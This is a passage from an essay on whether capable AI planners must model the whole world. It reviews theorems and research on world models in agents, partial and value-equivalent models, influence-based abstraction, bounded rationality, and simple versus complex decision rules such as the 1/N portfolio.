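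For rare events, however, the error bound can exceed the probability itself. At depth 51, it is twice the probability when P is 0.01. A door that opens on 1% of pushes has a 78% chance of staying shut through all 25 tries, so even a perfect agent bets that it won't open. The agent would make the same bets for any probability up to about 2.7%, so the method couldn't distinguish such a door from a wall. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the probability would take 9,900 tries. Many facts from outside a domain matter only through unusual events, such as a sudden change in drug law, so a planner could do very well on moderately long goals without encoding them. It might still encode them, since the bound only describes what an agent must encode.

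Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement and extracted models from the agents' choices. With bets of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, yet the method still recovered fairly accurate models. But the agents already planned with explicit models learned from their training data, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover such a model from choices alone. It doesn't test whether agents without a model would acquire one.

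The theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses the model. It proves that the agent's responses to goals contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. A fact could be inferable from the agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't store it as a separate piece of knowledge or use it in planning.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula gives no limit when n = 1, because it divides by zero. Theorem 2 shows that this is not just a weakness of the method Richens and colleagues used. The theorem concerns short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that they must reach immediately after their first action.

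To choose perfectly, a short-sighted agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If pushing a door works better than pulling it, the agent pushes, whether the chances of success are 90% and 20% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect short-sighted choices need not narrow down any transition probability. Their proof uses environments where every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal and the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities.

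A short-sighted agent may have a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed. Software that picks the molecule most likely to bind in the next test is close to this case, while a system that plans a ten-year drug programme is not. The theorem therefore gives some support to the idea that long-term planning requires world models, as Yudkowsky's worry about plans and their consequences suggests, but none to the idea that every high-performing system needs one.

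### Randomness and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and sees everything relevant about its environment, but few real systems meet either condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that acts at random can partly hide what it knows. If it flips a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons, it always gets at least half the best possible chance of winning, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. The guarantee is also weaker. For a perfect agent, 25 tries and a true probability of 0.5, the largest possible error rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. The result is stronger for agents that don't randomise, because Cifuentes recovers a model of their environment using only goals that offer a choice between two sequences.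 The original bets combine many sequences, since ten pushes can produce three openings in 120 orders.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension to hidden states has an odd consequence. Even if every state looks identical to the agent, it must still encode the probabilities of moving between them to succeed, because the goals refer to the true states rather than to what the agent sees. The goals have no deadline, so after choosing a button, the agent can wander at random until it happens to complete the tries, and it may never notice that it has succeeded. Cifuentes suggests that penalizing delay might make the theorem false. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and everything looks the same, the agent can be perfect without knowing anything about the underlying world.

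Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* reaches a more modest conclusion about hidden states. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information.) The paper assumes that the environment can repeatedly return to its starting point, so a researcher can recreate a situation and probe the agent again. Under that assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. A drug planner, for example, might have to predict what trial records will show next month, but not necessarily represent the private lives that produced them.

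Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent performs well on average across a specified family of goals, not that it is competent at every goal. This is much more realistic, given that every agent in Richens and colleagues' experiment failed completely on at least one goal. But the guarantee also holds only on average, so an agent could be badly wrong about a few transitions. Nayebi proves related results for agents that see only part of their environment. Strong performance requires such an agent's memory to distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions.

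Nayebi also shows that even a perfect table of transition probabilities does not generally determine what would have happened under a different action. A planner could know how often tumour patients survive on each dose of a drug and still not know whether a particular patient who died on one dose would have survived on another.

### Agents that must cope with change

A separate theorem concerns agents that have one task but must keep performing well as their environment changes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) represent the environment as a network of causally linked variables, some of which influence the agent's utility (its measure of success). They consider local changes to variables in the network, such as fixing one at a certain value, shifting it or adding noise.

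If an agent makes the best decision under all such changes and all random mixtures of them, its decisions determine the causal network of everything that influences its utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a cause makes outcomes more variable without changing their average, and so never affects which decision is best. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, a researcher can still recover an approximate network, with errors that grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall.

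This theorem sounds the most like the whole-world claim. According to *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, the agent must learn the causal structure of "the entire world upstream of the utility variable". Suppose a system forecasts how many volunteers will complete a drug trial. The upstream causes include travel times, school holidays and employers' rules about leave. To stay accurate no matter how these changed, the system would have to encode how they all affect attendance.

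But the theorem assumes that the forecaster stays accurate under all those changes. Most forecasters face only a few of them, and developers can retrain a forecaster when employers change their rules. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it covers the forecaster but not a planner that changes volunteers' lives by running the trial.

Coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a cancer patient's state consists of tumour size and a blood marker. A planner that can reach any goal in this environment must encode how each dose changes the two measurements together. As Richens and colleagues explain, that information does not generally reveal whether the tumour affects the marker or the reverse. The planner would need to encode the direction of causation to cope with someone altering the marker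 directly.

### What the theorems lend to the whole-world claim

All these results start with an environment the researcher has already specified, which could be as small as a chessboard. They do not determine how many states a domain needs, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

A defender of the whole-world claim could reply that the researcher isn't free to choose what the state includes. Theorem 1 assumes that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Holidays break that assumption if the state contains only medical measurements, because volunteers with identical measurements will miss different numbers of visits in May and December. Adding the calendar to the state fixes this, but the researcher might then have to add employers and insurers for the same reason.

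Often, though, a planner needs to know only the average effect of what the state omits. Suppose one volunteer in five drops out for reasons that the state omits. If that rate is steady and nothing in the records predicts who will leave, the planner can treat dropping out as a random event with probability 0.2, and the theorem doesn't require it to encode anything more. An omitted cause matters when the planner could anticipate how it varies or could do something about it. The proofs can't show how common such causes are in medicine or engineering.

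The drug example also violates the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other, since no treatment brings back a patient who has died. The bets rely on this assumption because the agent must return to the same state repeatedly. A similar theorem might hold for irreversible environments, but Theorem 1 does not cover them.

A more basic problem is that the theorems assume an agent that is competent across a wide range of goals. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so offering 25 bets on each would mean 50,000 goals. An agent good at all of them must know its environment well. But a company developing a cancer drug has no reason to train its planner on most goals of this kind, and Nayebi stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. The theorems would support the whole-world claim only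 if excelling at one domain made a system this broadly competent, and none of them shows that it does.

The proofs support a conditional version of the claim. Richens and colleagues point out that doing well on even a fairly small set of simple tasks can require an accurate model of the environment, which could in principle be used for any other goal there. If a company trained its planner on many varied tasks involving regulators, factories and insurers, the planner might have to encode how these institutions behave, in a form that would help with goals it wasn't trained on. This resembles what Yudkowsky expects, but it depends on how varied the tasks are as well as on how well the planner does them.

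The proofs give less support to the fifth premise, that separate pieces of knowledge will merge into one general model. Nayebi proves that when the tests fall into separate blocks, strong performance favours a modular internal structure. If the tasks in drug development divide cleanly into chemistry, regulation and manufacturing, pressure to perform well could keep a planner's knowledge of them separate.

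## Proofs that a partial model can be enough

Other researchers start with a fixed task and ask how much a model can leave out or get wrong before a planner using it chooses worse actions. Most of this work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error.

### Models that are wrong where it doesn't matter

Suppose a delivery driver is considering a turn that leads half the time to a clear street and half the time to a traffic jam. The driver can expect to earn another $10 that day from the clear street and nothing from the jam, so the turn is worth $5 on average. The driver's model wrongly predicts that the turn always leads to a third street, from which the driver can expect to earn $5. The model still gives the turn the right value, so the driver makes the same choice as someone with a perfect model.

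Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and a function v gives each state a value. Many planners improve their estimates of value by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state according to the model, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and functions, if this update gives the same results in both.

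Equivalence therefore depends on what the planner uses the model for. If the driver starts to care about fuel as well as earnings, the three streets may have quite different values, and the faulty map may lead to bad turns. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until only the perfect one remains. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities contain 1,900 independent numbers. Equivalence for every policy and ten independent functions can leave as many as 1,000 of them undetermined, while equivalence for every policy and twenty independent functions determines them all.

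The researchers also compared two ways of training a model from the same random experience in small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. One model learned to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and the other learned to give the right updates. The second model generally led to better policies, especially when the researchers limited the models' size. A small model that tries to predict everything uses some of its capacity for details the planner never needs.

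A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), relaxes the requirement. A model only has to give the correct long-run value for each policy, not the right result for every intermediate update. Many models can pass this test even when it covers all possible policies, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. If a feature of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects any policy's value, a model can be completely wrong about how that feature changes. The paper argues that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns roughly this kind of model.

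These proofs are compatible with the theorems of Richens and colleagues, because the values in these proofs come from a single reward function, whereas Richens and colleagues consider agents that can pursue many goals in the same environment. A feature that is irrelevant to one goal may be essential to another, so a planner with more goals can safely ignore fewer features.

*Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (Alver and Precup, 2023) considers models that omit irrelevant features. In its example, a squirrel has to reach a nut without getting caught by a hawk. The squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction are relevant, but a correct model can omit the cloud, the wind and the weather without losing any value. In a standard planning method, including one irrelevant yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states and roughly quadruples the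 computation needed for each planning step. When data are limited, the smaller model also has a better guarantee on the quality of its plans because there are fewer transitions to estimate.

Someone who holds the whole-world claim could accept all of this. The weather would be relevant if the hawk hunted only in dry weather, and they claim that real domains are full of such connections.

### One junction in a city

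A second line of work, on a method called influence-based abstraction, shows that a planner can sometimes leave out even things that affect its success. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) present the method most fully in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*. In their example, a waiter may need to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it.

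Suppose a controller sets the traffic lights at one junction in a city of 100 junctions. If each junction can be in ten states, such as ten patterns of queues, the city can be in 10¹⁰⁰ states, too many for any computer to list. But the rest of the city may affect this junction only through four roads, each of which either delivers a car at a given moment or doesn't. The four roads have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so the junction and its inflows have only 10 × 16 = 160 states.

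The local model also needs the probabilities of the next inflows. If the controller's actions don't affect these probabilities, and the current inflows contain all the available information about the next ones, the controller can plan as well with 160 states as with a model of the whole city. The local model doesn't need to include whether the cars are coming from a school or a football match.

In general, the local model loses no value under four conditions:

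- It includes everything that directly affects the controller's rewards and observations.
- Everyone else follows a fixed policy.
- The planner remembers whatever part of its local history helps to predict what will cross the boundary.
- Given that history, the predicted probabilities are exactly right.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best plan in such a model is also the best plan in the full model. They call the boundary prediction a sufficient statistic because it keeps everything about the outside that matters for the decision.

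The history that a partial model has to remember can be short. In one of their examples, a rover on Mars moves more reliably once a satellite has sent it a route. The satellite's decision may depend on its battery and on the needs of other rovers, but the rover can ignore these and predict only whether a route will arrive. Once a route is available it stays available, so the rover only has to remember when, if ever, the route arrived.

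"No loss" here means no loss compared with a planner that has the full model and the same observations. Under the theorem, a planner can drop hidden facts without loss, but dropping observations generally reduces the value it can achieve. So with its sensors fixed, the controller gains nothing by also modelling the streets those sensors don't cover. Information about the rest of the city could still help, because a camera at the next junction might let the controller do better than any planner without one.

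### Where the boundary prediction comes from

Oliehoek and colleagues warn that calculating the exact boundary prediction is usually very hard. It can require reasoning about the system that the local model was supposed to leave out.

An easier option is to learn an approximate prediction. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, simulated a network of four junctions, recorded what one controller could see and which cars reached it, and trained a neural network to predict the arrivals. The controller then had a local model, but producing the training data required a simulator of the whole road network. In a real city, road sensors could record the arrivals instead, so nobody would need a model of the city. A market price can similarly summarise distant events for a buyer.

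A prediction learned in this way can go out of date. If the city closes a bridge, the old probabilities may be wrong even though nothing at the junction has changed, and the controller may be unable to foresee the closure from local information. The same problem arises when other junctions get new controllers. The theory allows the other controllers to react to events, and even to learn, if they follow a fixed rule that the boundary prediction takes into account. But if engineers are redesigning several controllers at once, each new design can change the arrivals that the others should expect. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (2022) extends the method to this case by giving each part of the network its own local simulator. The paper reports that many controllers can learn together without heavy computation, and that the method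 partly reduces the instability caused by their learning at the same time.

Prediction is also harder when the controller's own actions affect later arrivals. In the four-junction test, cars that left the controlled junction could re-enter the network by another road and change what other traffic lights did, which later changed the arrivals. Current inflows are then not enough for a prediction, because the controller must also account for the cars it released earlier.

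This can make an exact local model enormous. If the controller has to remember the four inflows and which of two settings its lights were on, there are 32 possibilities at each step. After 66 steps, or eleven minutes if each step lasts ten seconds, there are more combinations of history and current queue than there are states of the entire city. A good summary of the history might be far smaller, but someone has to find it, and a small one may not exist.

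Congeduti and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an imperfect prediction can cost:

loss ≤ 2h²Rε

Here h is the number of steps in the plan, R is the largest possible reward or penalty at any step, and ε is the largest error in the boundary prediction for any step and any history. Each error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. If a car has a 50% chance of arriving and the model predicts 50.5%, the error is 0.01, with 0.005 from "car" and 0.005 from "no car".

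If the controller can earn between 0 and 1 point at each step and its largest prediction error is 0.01, it loses at most 2 of a possible 10 points over ten steps. Over 100 steps, the limit on its loss rises to 200 points, which is meaningless because the controller can't earn more than 100. Bringing the limit back down to 2 points would require predictions a hundred times more accurate.

A partial model is therefore provably close to lossless when its worst boundary error is small compared with 1/h. Longer plans need much better predictions for the same guarantee, which fits the intuition that planning further ahead requires wider knowledge. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller. In a test with the rover, plans made with the learned model were nearly optimal after about six passes through the training data. Across the tests, lower average prediction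 error was associated with better performance.

An average can hide rare failures, though. A network trained without data from an evacuation may predict arrivals very well on ordinary days but badly during an evacuation. The guarantee covers the evacuation only if the prediction is good for that history too.

### Agents smaller than their world

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) gives a reason why even a very strong planner can't avoid these problems by building a complete model of the world. An agent is part of its environment, so a model of every detail would have to include the agent, and that part alone would have to be as big as the whole agent.

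In 2024 the reinforcement-learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far bigger than any agent in it. An agent with limited capacity therefore has to approximate, and if it can't learn the best fixed solution, it should keep adjusting an approximate one to its current circumstances. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true even as computing power grows exponentially. One reason is that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model.

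*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea precise by treating an agent as a program that runs inside its environment. However large the agent is, its environment has more capacity. One of the paper's examples, Conway's Game of Life, also shows why longer plans can depend on more of the surroundings. The game is played on a grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour two steps ahead can require the colours of 24 surrounding cells, rising to 440 for ten steps and 40,400 for 100 steps.

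Traffic is similar. The cars that will reach a junction in the next minute are already close to it, but those that will arrive in an hour could be almost anywhere in the city. Unlike someone predicting the exact state of a cell in the Game of Life, a traffic controller may need only the average flow an hour from now, and it can revise its plan as cars appear.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), the idea that AI models trained in different ways and on different data are converging on a shared picture of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in sufficiently varied simulations might work in the real world without further training. But a shared picture could still leave out much detail, so the two hypotheses may be less opposed than they seem.

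The big world hypothesis rules out a perfect model of everything, but defenders of the whole-world claim don't need a perfect model. The hypothesis doesn't determine whether a planner with limited capacity should model one domain in detail or the whole world coarsely. A street plan of one town and a map of the world can contain the same amount of information, and both are approximations. The partial-model view also needs the premise that a detailed model of one domain is usually the better choice.

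### Accurate in some places and wrong in others

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the big world hypothesis and ask what an agent's success reveals when the agent is good at only some things. They first argue that an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level on every possible goal.

Suppose an agent gets through a door 90% as often as the best possible agent would, and its goal is to go through the door and return to the start many times in a row. After 22 rounds, its chance of having succeeded every time is less than a tenth of the best possible chance, because 0.9²² is about 0.098. An agent that is 99% as good as the best falls below a tenth after 230 rounds. Any agent that is less than 100% as good as the best will fall below a tenth if the goal requires enough rounds.

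The proof assumes that the agent chooses its actions based only on the current state and the goal. It also assumes that the agent makes the same mistakes in every round as it does when it faces the task once. The proof would not apply to an agent that handled the long goal better than the short one.

Richens and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it requires a bounded failure rate only for goals up to a chosen depth. Greater depth makes their estimates more accurate, but it also makes it harder for an imperfect agent to meet that requirement on every goal.

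Lu and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a local one. They offer the agent bets about a single transition, such as whether a sticky door will open, and ignore how it performs elsewhere. If its failure rate on those bets is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of the true probability P with a limited error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

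Here n is the number of times the agent tries the door. With 25 tries, a perfect agent and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.02, compared with 0.10 under the earlier theorem. If δ is 0.1, the maximum error rises to about 0.055. But to check that the agent qualifies, the researcher must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. So the method can verify part of an agent's model, but it can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar world from the agent.

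We can learn much less from the agent's behaviour where it performs badly. Lu and colleagues prove that it is possible to construct a false environment in which the same poor choices would be good. An observer who saw only the choices might conclude that the agent had an accurate model of that environment.

The researchers illustrated the local result in a maze with 625 positions. They gave an agent an incomplete map and identified the moves for which the map was reliable. They placed a key and a door at reliable points, and a pen and some paper at unreliable ones. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. The experiment shows that an agent can be excellent at one long task while its model of the surrounding area is poor. It doesn't show how often important steps fall where an agent's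 model is good, because the researchers chose where to put the objects after testing the map.

This matters most for tasks that depend on a few bottlenecks. In a drug programme, regulatory approval is a bottleneck outside chemistry. A planner that modelled approval badly could fail however good its molecules were, but it could still succeed with a poor model of the rest of the government. A domain would give a planner reason to build a general model only if its bottlenecks were many and varied, or kept changing as the planner improved.

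## Why skilled planners leave most of the world out

No planner can model everything. Two American scholars worked on this problem in the 1950s, long before it became part of the debate about AI.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who makes only one decision in life, choosing a complete plan for everything that could happen. He thought nobody could plan even a picnic this way. People instead reason about what he called "small worlds", which ignore most distinctions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella considers the chance of rain but not next year's election. Savage admitted he had no precise rule for choosing a small world, and thought it took judgement and experience.

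The economist Herbert Simon studied how people decide when they lack the knowledge and computing power for an ideal choice, an approach now called bounded rationality. According to *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009), Simon proposed that people "satisfice". A house buyer, for example, sets a standard and takes the first house that meets it. Simon attributed the difficulty of choosing ideally to the task as well as the mind. No computer can find the perfect strategy for chess, for instance, although one exists.

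Defenders of the whole-world claim can accept all this and reply that it describes planners short of data or computing power. A stronger planner, they can say, would find uses for facts that a weaker one was right to ignore. Planners have four reasons for leaving facts out, and this reply works much better against some than others.

### Facts that change the result but not the choice

The **value of information** is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a fact is known before choosing. If U(a, s) is the payoff from action a when the world is in state s, then:

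value of information = E[max U(a, s)] − max E[U(a, s)]

E is the average over possible states, and "max" means choosing the best action. In the first term the planner learns the state before choosing, and in the second it chooses without knowing it.

Suppose a drug company can buy an ingredient locally or overseas. Buying locally earns it $10 million. Buying overseas earns it $14 million, or nothing if a strike closes a distant port. The probability of a strike is 0.1, so buying overseas earns 0.9 × $14 million = $12.6 million on average, and the company chooses that. If it could find out about the strike in advance, it would buy locally when necessary and earn 0.9 × $14 million + 0.1 × $10 million = $13.6 million on average, so the information is worth $1 million.

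Now suppose the company has enough of the ingredient in stock to earn $11 million from B even during a strike. The strike still costs it $3 million, but B earns more than A either way, so advance knowledge of the strike is worth nothing. The company can leave the port's labour relations out of its model even though they affect its profits.

The pebble from Arbital is an extreme case. A planner who throws it can't control its pull on the Moon. No throw would serve the planner's purposes there better than any other, so calculating the pull would waste time.

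But the value of a fact depends on the available actions, and a stronger planner may think of more of them. Suppose it finds a third option, booking cargo planes early, which earns $13 million if there is a strike and $9 million otherwise. Without advance knowledge, the planes earn $9.4 million on average, compared with $13.7 million for B. With advance knowledge, the company can book the planes only when there will be a strike, which raises its average to $13.9 million. Knowing about the strike in advance was worth nothing with the first two options, but it is worth $200,000 with the third.

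But new options can also make facts less valuable. In the case where B earns nothing during a strike, the planner could find a way of splitting the order that earns $13.8 million whatever happens. Knowing in advance whether there will be a strike would then raise the average only to $13.98 million, so the value of knowing would fall from $1 million to $180,000. Many good plans similarly use spare stock or a second supplier to make outside events matter less.

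The value of knowing about an event also has a limit, however ingenious the planner. If B earns $11 million during a strike and no plan could earn more than $14 million, knowing about the strike can't be worth more than 0.1 × $3 million, or $300,000. This reason for ignoring facts therefore still holds despite the reply for any single event that is rare or cheap to absorb. It is weaker for thousands of such events together, because their small values could add up.

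### Correcting instead of predicting

A thermostat measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. It can do this without a model of the weather, the insulation or an open window, because they all eventually affect the temperature and the same correction works for each.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended a similar principle in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), which he had used to build mobile robots. One layer of control kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No central component held a model of the surroundings. Brooks concluded that it was better to "use the world as its own model", with the robot sensing its surroundings again instead of predicting them.

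People do this too. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball fielder can catch a ball that is already high in the air by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The fielder can ignore the ball's speed and spin, the wind and the air resistance, and doesn't need to predict where the ball will land. Dogs chasing a Frisbee also keep a constant angle. The rule fails if the ball has only just left the bat. In that case, the fielder needs a slightly different rule, which is to run so that the ball appears to rise at a constant rate.

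Engineers also use trial and error in place of prediction. They can adjust a reactor's temperature a little at a time and keep the changes that raise the yield, without a theory of the reaction. Similarly, a drug-trial planner that adds another hospital whenever enrolment lags doesn't need to know whether the cause was a bus strike or a competing trial.

This works only if errors appear soon and the planner can still correct them. In a house that takes three hours to warm up, a thermostat with a weather forecast would do better than one without. A planner also gets feedback only on what it measures. Volunteers may lose trust in a hospital long before enrolment falls, and a planner that tracks only enrolment would not notice until then.

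Long plans with a single result at the end are especially hard to learn from. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that the chance of a useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps if every step might lead to a dead end. With a 5% risk per step, about 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which is rarely possible in the real world.

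A stronger planner would therefore gain most from prediction where feedback is slow or mistakes are irreversible, as they often are in medicine. It would gain little where feedback is fast and easy to get. For example, a thermostat with a weather model could hardly improve on one that already keeps a small room within half a degree of its target.

### Fewer variables, better predictions

A model can also predict worse because it includes more. Statisticians explain this by splitting its average squared error into three parts:

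error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the model's predictions are from the truth when averaged over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part that no model can predict.

Suppose a planner wants to predict how many visits a trial volunteer will miss. Volunteers who live one standard deviation further from the hospital than average miss 0.1 more visits, and everything else adds random variation with a variance of 1. Leaving distance out of the model adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error through bias. Estimating its effect from n volunteers avoids this bias but adds about 1/n through variance. With 25 volunteers that is 0.04, so it is better to leave distance out even though it affects how many visits people miss. Including distance improves the predictions only with more than about 100 volunteers,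 and with 400 the error from variance falls to 0.0025.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying complexity to samples of 30 observations. More complex curves always fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted new observations. In an artificial example where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve could have matched the true pattern.

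Their best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, it checks clues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, starting with those that have been most reliable. It bases its guess on the first clue that distinguishes the cities and ignores the rest. Across 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, it used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for multiple regression, and its predictions were more accurate. Regression did better only on the data used to fit it.

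The rule reduces variance by ignoring how the clues are related, but this can make its predictions worse. In an artificial environment with uncorrelated clues, a version that accounted for the relationships predicted better. Gigerenzer and Brighton expect simple rules to do best when observations are few and noisy. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes their claim that most people use such rules, which is a separate question from whether the rules work.

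An older tradition holds that ignoring freely available information is always a mistake. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended in 1947 that people use all the available evidence when estimating a probability, and the statistician I. J. Good later argued for much the same principle. The volunteer example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the planner knows that effects of this kind are typically about 0.1 in size. With 25 volunteers, it can multiply its estimate by 0.2. This adds an average of 0.008 to its squared error, compared with 0.01 if it ignores distance and 0.04 if it uses the full estimate. The first planner did worse with the extra information because it gave that information too much weight. But the better method requires background knowledge from outside the sample about how large such effects usually are.

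However, more data don't always make a complex model more accurate than a simple one. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when a model trained in one environment is used in another. Suppose a flexible model has perfectly learned a curved pattern at one hospital, but the curve is only 30% as strong at the next. The flexible model is wrong by 70% of the original curve, while a straight-line model that ignores the curve is wrong by only 30%. The straight-line model is more accurate whenever less than half of the curve carries over, however much data the first hospital provided.

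Lin and colleagues add that a linear model has no such protection if the linear part of the relationship changes. They suggest that curves can fail to carry over because the link between recorded measurements and unrecorded causes varies from place to place. A planner that understood those causes could adjust the curve for the new hospital, so the same result can also support the case for wider knowledge.

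### The 1/N portfolio

A famous comparison of simple and complex decision rules comes from finance. In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of expected return and risk. His method requires estimates of every asset's average return and of how the returns vary together. The 1/N rule needs no estimates and puts an equal share into each of the N assets. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that Markowitz used the 1/N rule for his own retirement savings.

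In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006; journal version 2009) tested 14 optimizing models against the 1/N rule on seven sets of monthly returns. Several of the models were designed to allow for errors in the estimates. In the main test, each month, every model used the previous ten years of returns to choose a portfolio for the next month. None of the models consistently beat 1/N on return relative to risk (the Sharpe ratio), the risk-free return that an investor would consider equally good, or the amount of trading.

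Small errors in estimated returns can have enormous effects on an optimized portfolio. In one example, two assets have the same risk and the same average return of 8%, and their returns almost always move together. The best portfolio splits the money equally between them. An investor who mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9% and follows Markowitz's method would put 635% of the money in that asset and bet 535% against the other.

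DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform 1/N, or equal shares, with a portfolio of 25 US assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50 assets. Investors typically use five or ten years of data. Optimizing should outperform equal shares when the data history is long, there are few assets and its true advantage is large. They stressed that they were using 1/N as a benchmark, not recommending it.

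Some critics blame the poor performance of optimized portfolios on the estimates used to build them. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argue that short samples of recent returns produce implausible expectations, and that optimized portfolios usually outperform when they use other estimates, even simple ones. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimizing. For these investors, considering more assets is an advantage.

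The original result has held up fairly well on newer data. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the test on six data sets running to 2023. Again, no method won on every data set, although more methods won on some of them than in the original study. On US industry portfolios, the Markowitz method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 with returns known in advance and 0.06 with predicted returns, compared with 0.22 for 1/N. But on another set, which included portfolios built around known drivers of returns, it scored 0.42 and 1/N scored 0.19. The finance researcher Bowei Li found that a group of Markowitz rules significantly beat 1/N in no more than 10% of data sets.

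Equal shares can also be exactly right. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine competing forecasts, a problem with the same mathematics. Equal weights minimise the variance of the combined error if every forecast's errors have the same total covariance with the errors of the whole group. Usually, though, the case for 1/N is that the investor doesn't know the true figures. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that 1/N can beat a portfolio built from estimates and still be far from the one the investor would choose with the true figures.

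Some researchers even deny that simplicity is safer when data are scarce. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, report that models with more parameters than observations predict US stock returns better than simple ones. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, replies that their complex model mostly amounts to a bet that recent returns will continue, which happened to work in the historical data. When he applied the method to artificial data in which returns tended to reverse, it resulted in the same bet and performed badly. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) finds that the complex model has no real advantage over predicting a constant return. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides by separating the number of features considered from the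 number of factors that end up mattering.

Of the four reasons, limited data is the most vulnerable to the objection that a stronger planner would leave less out, because better data or better use of them can turn a harmful variable into a useful one. But 500 years of stable monthly returns may never exist, and a planner can't always make up for missing data by reasoning better. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) provides modest evidence of what newer methods can do. In its tests, 11 of 15 combinations of method and objective beat equal shares over six months, and 10 of 15 did over about two and a half years.

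### How far ahead it pays to look

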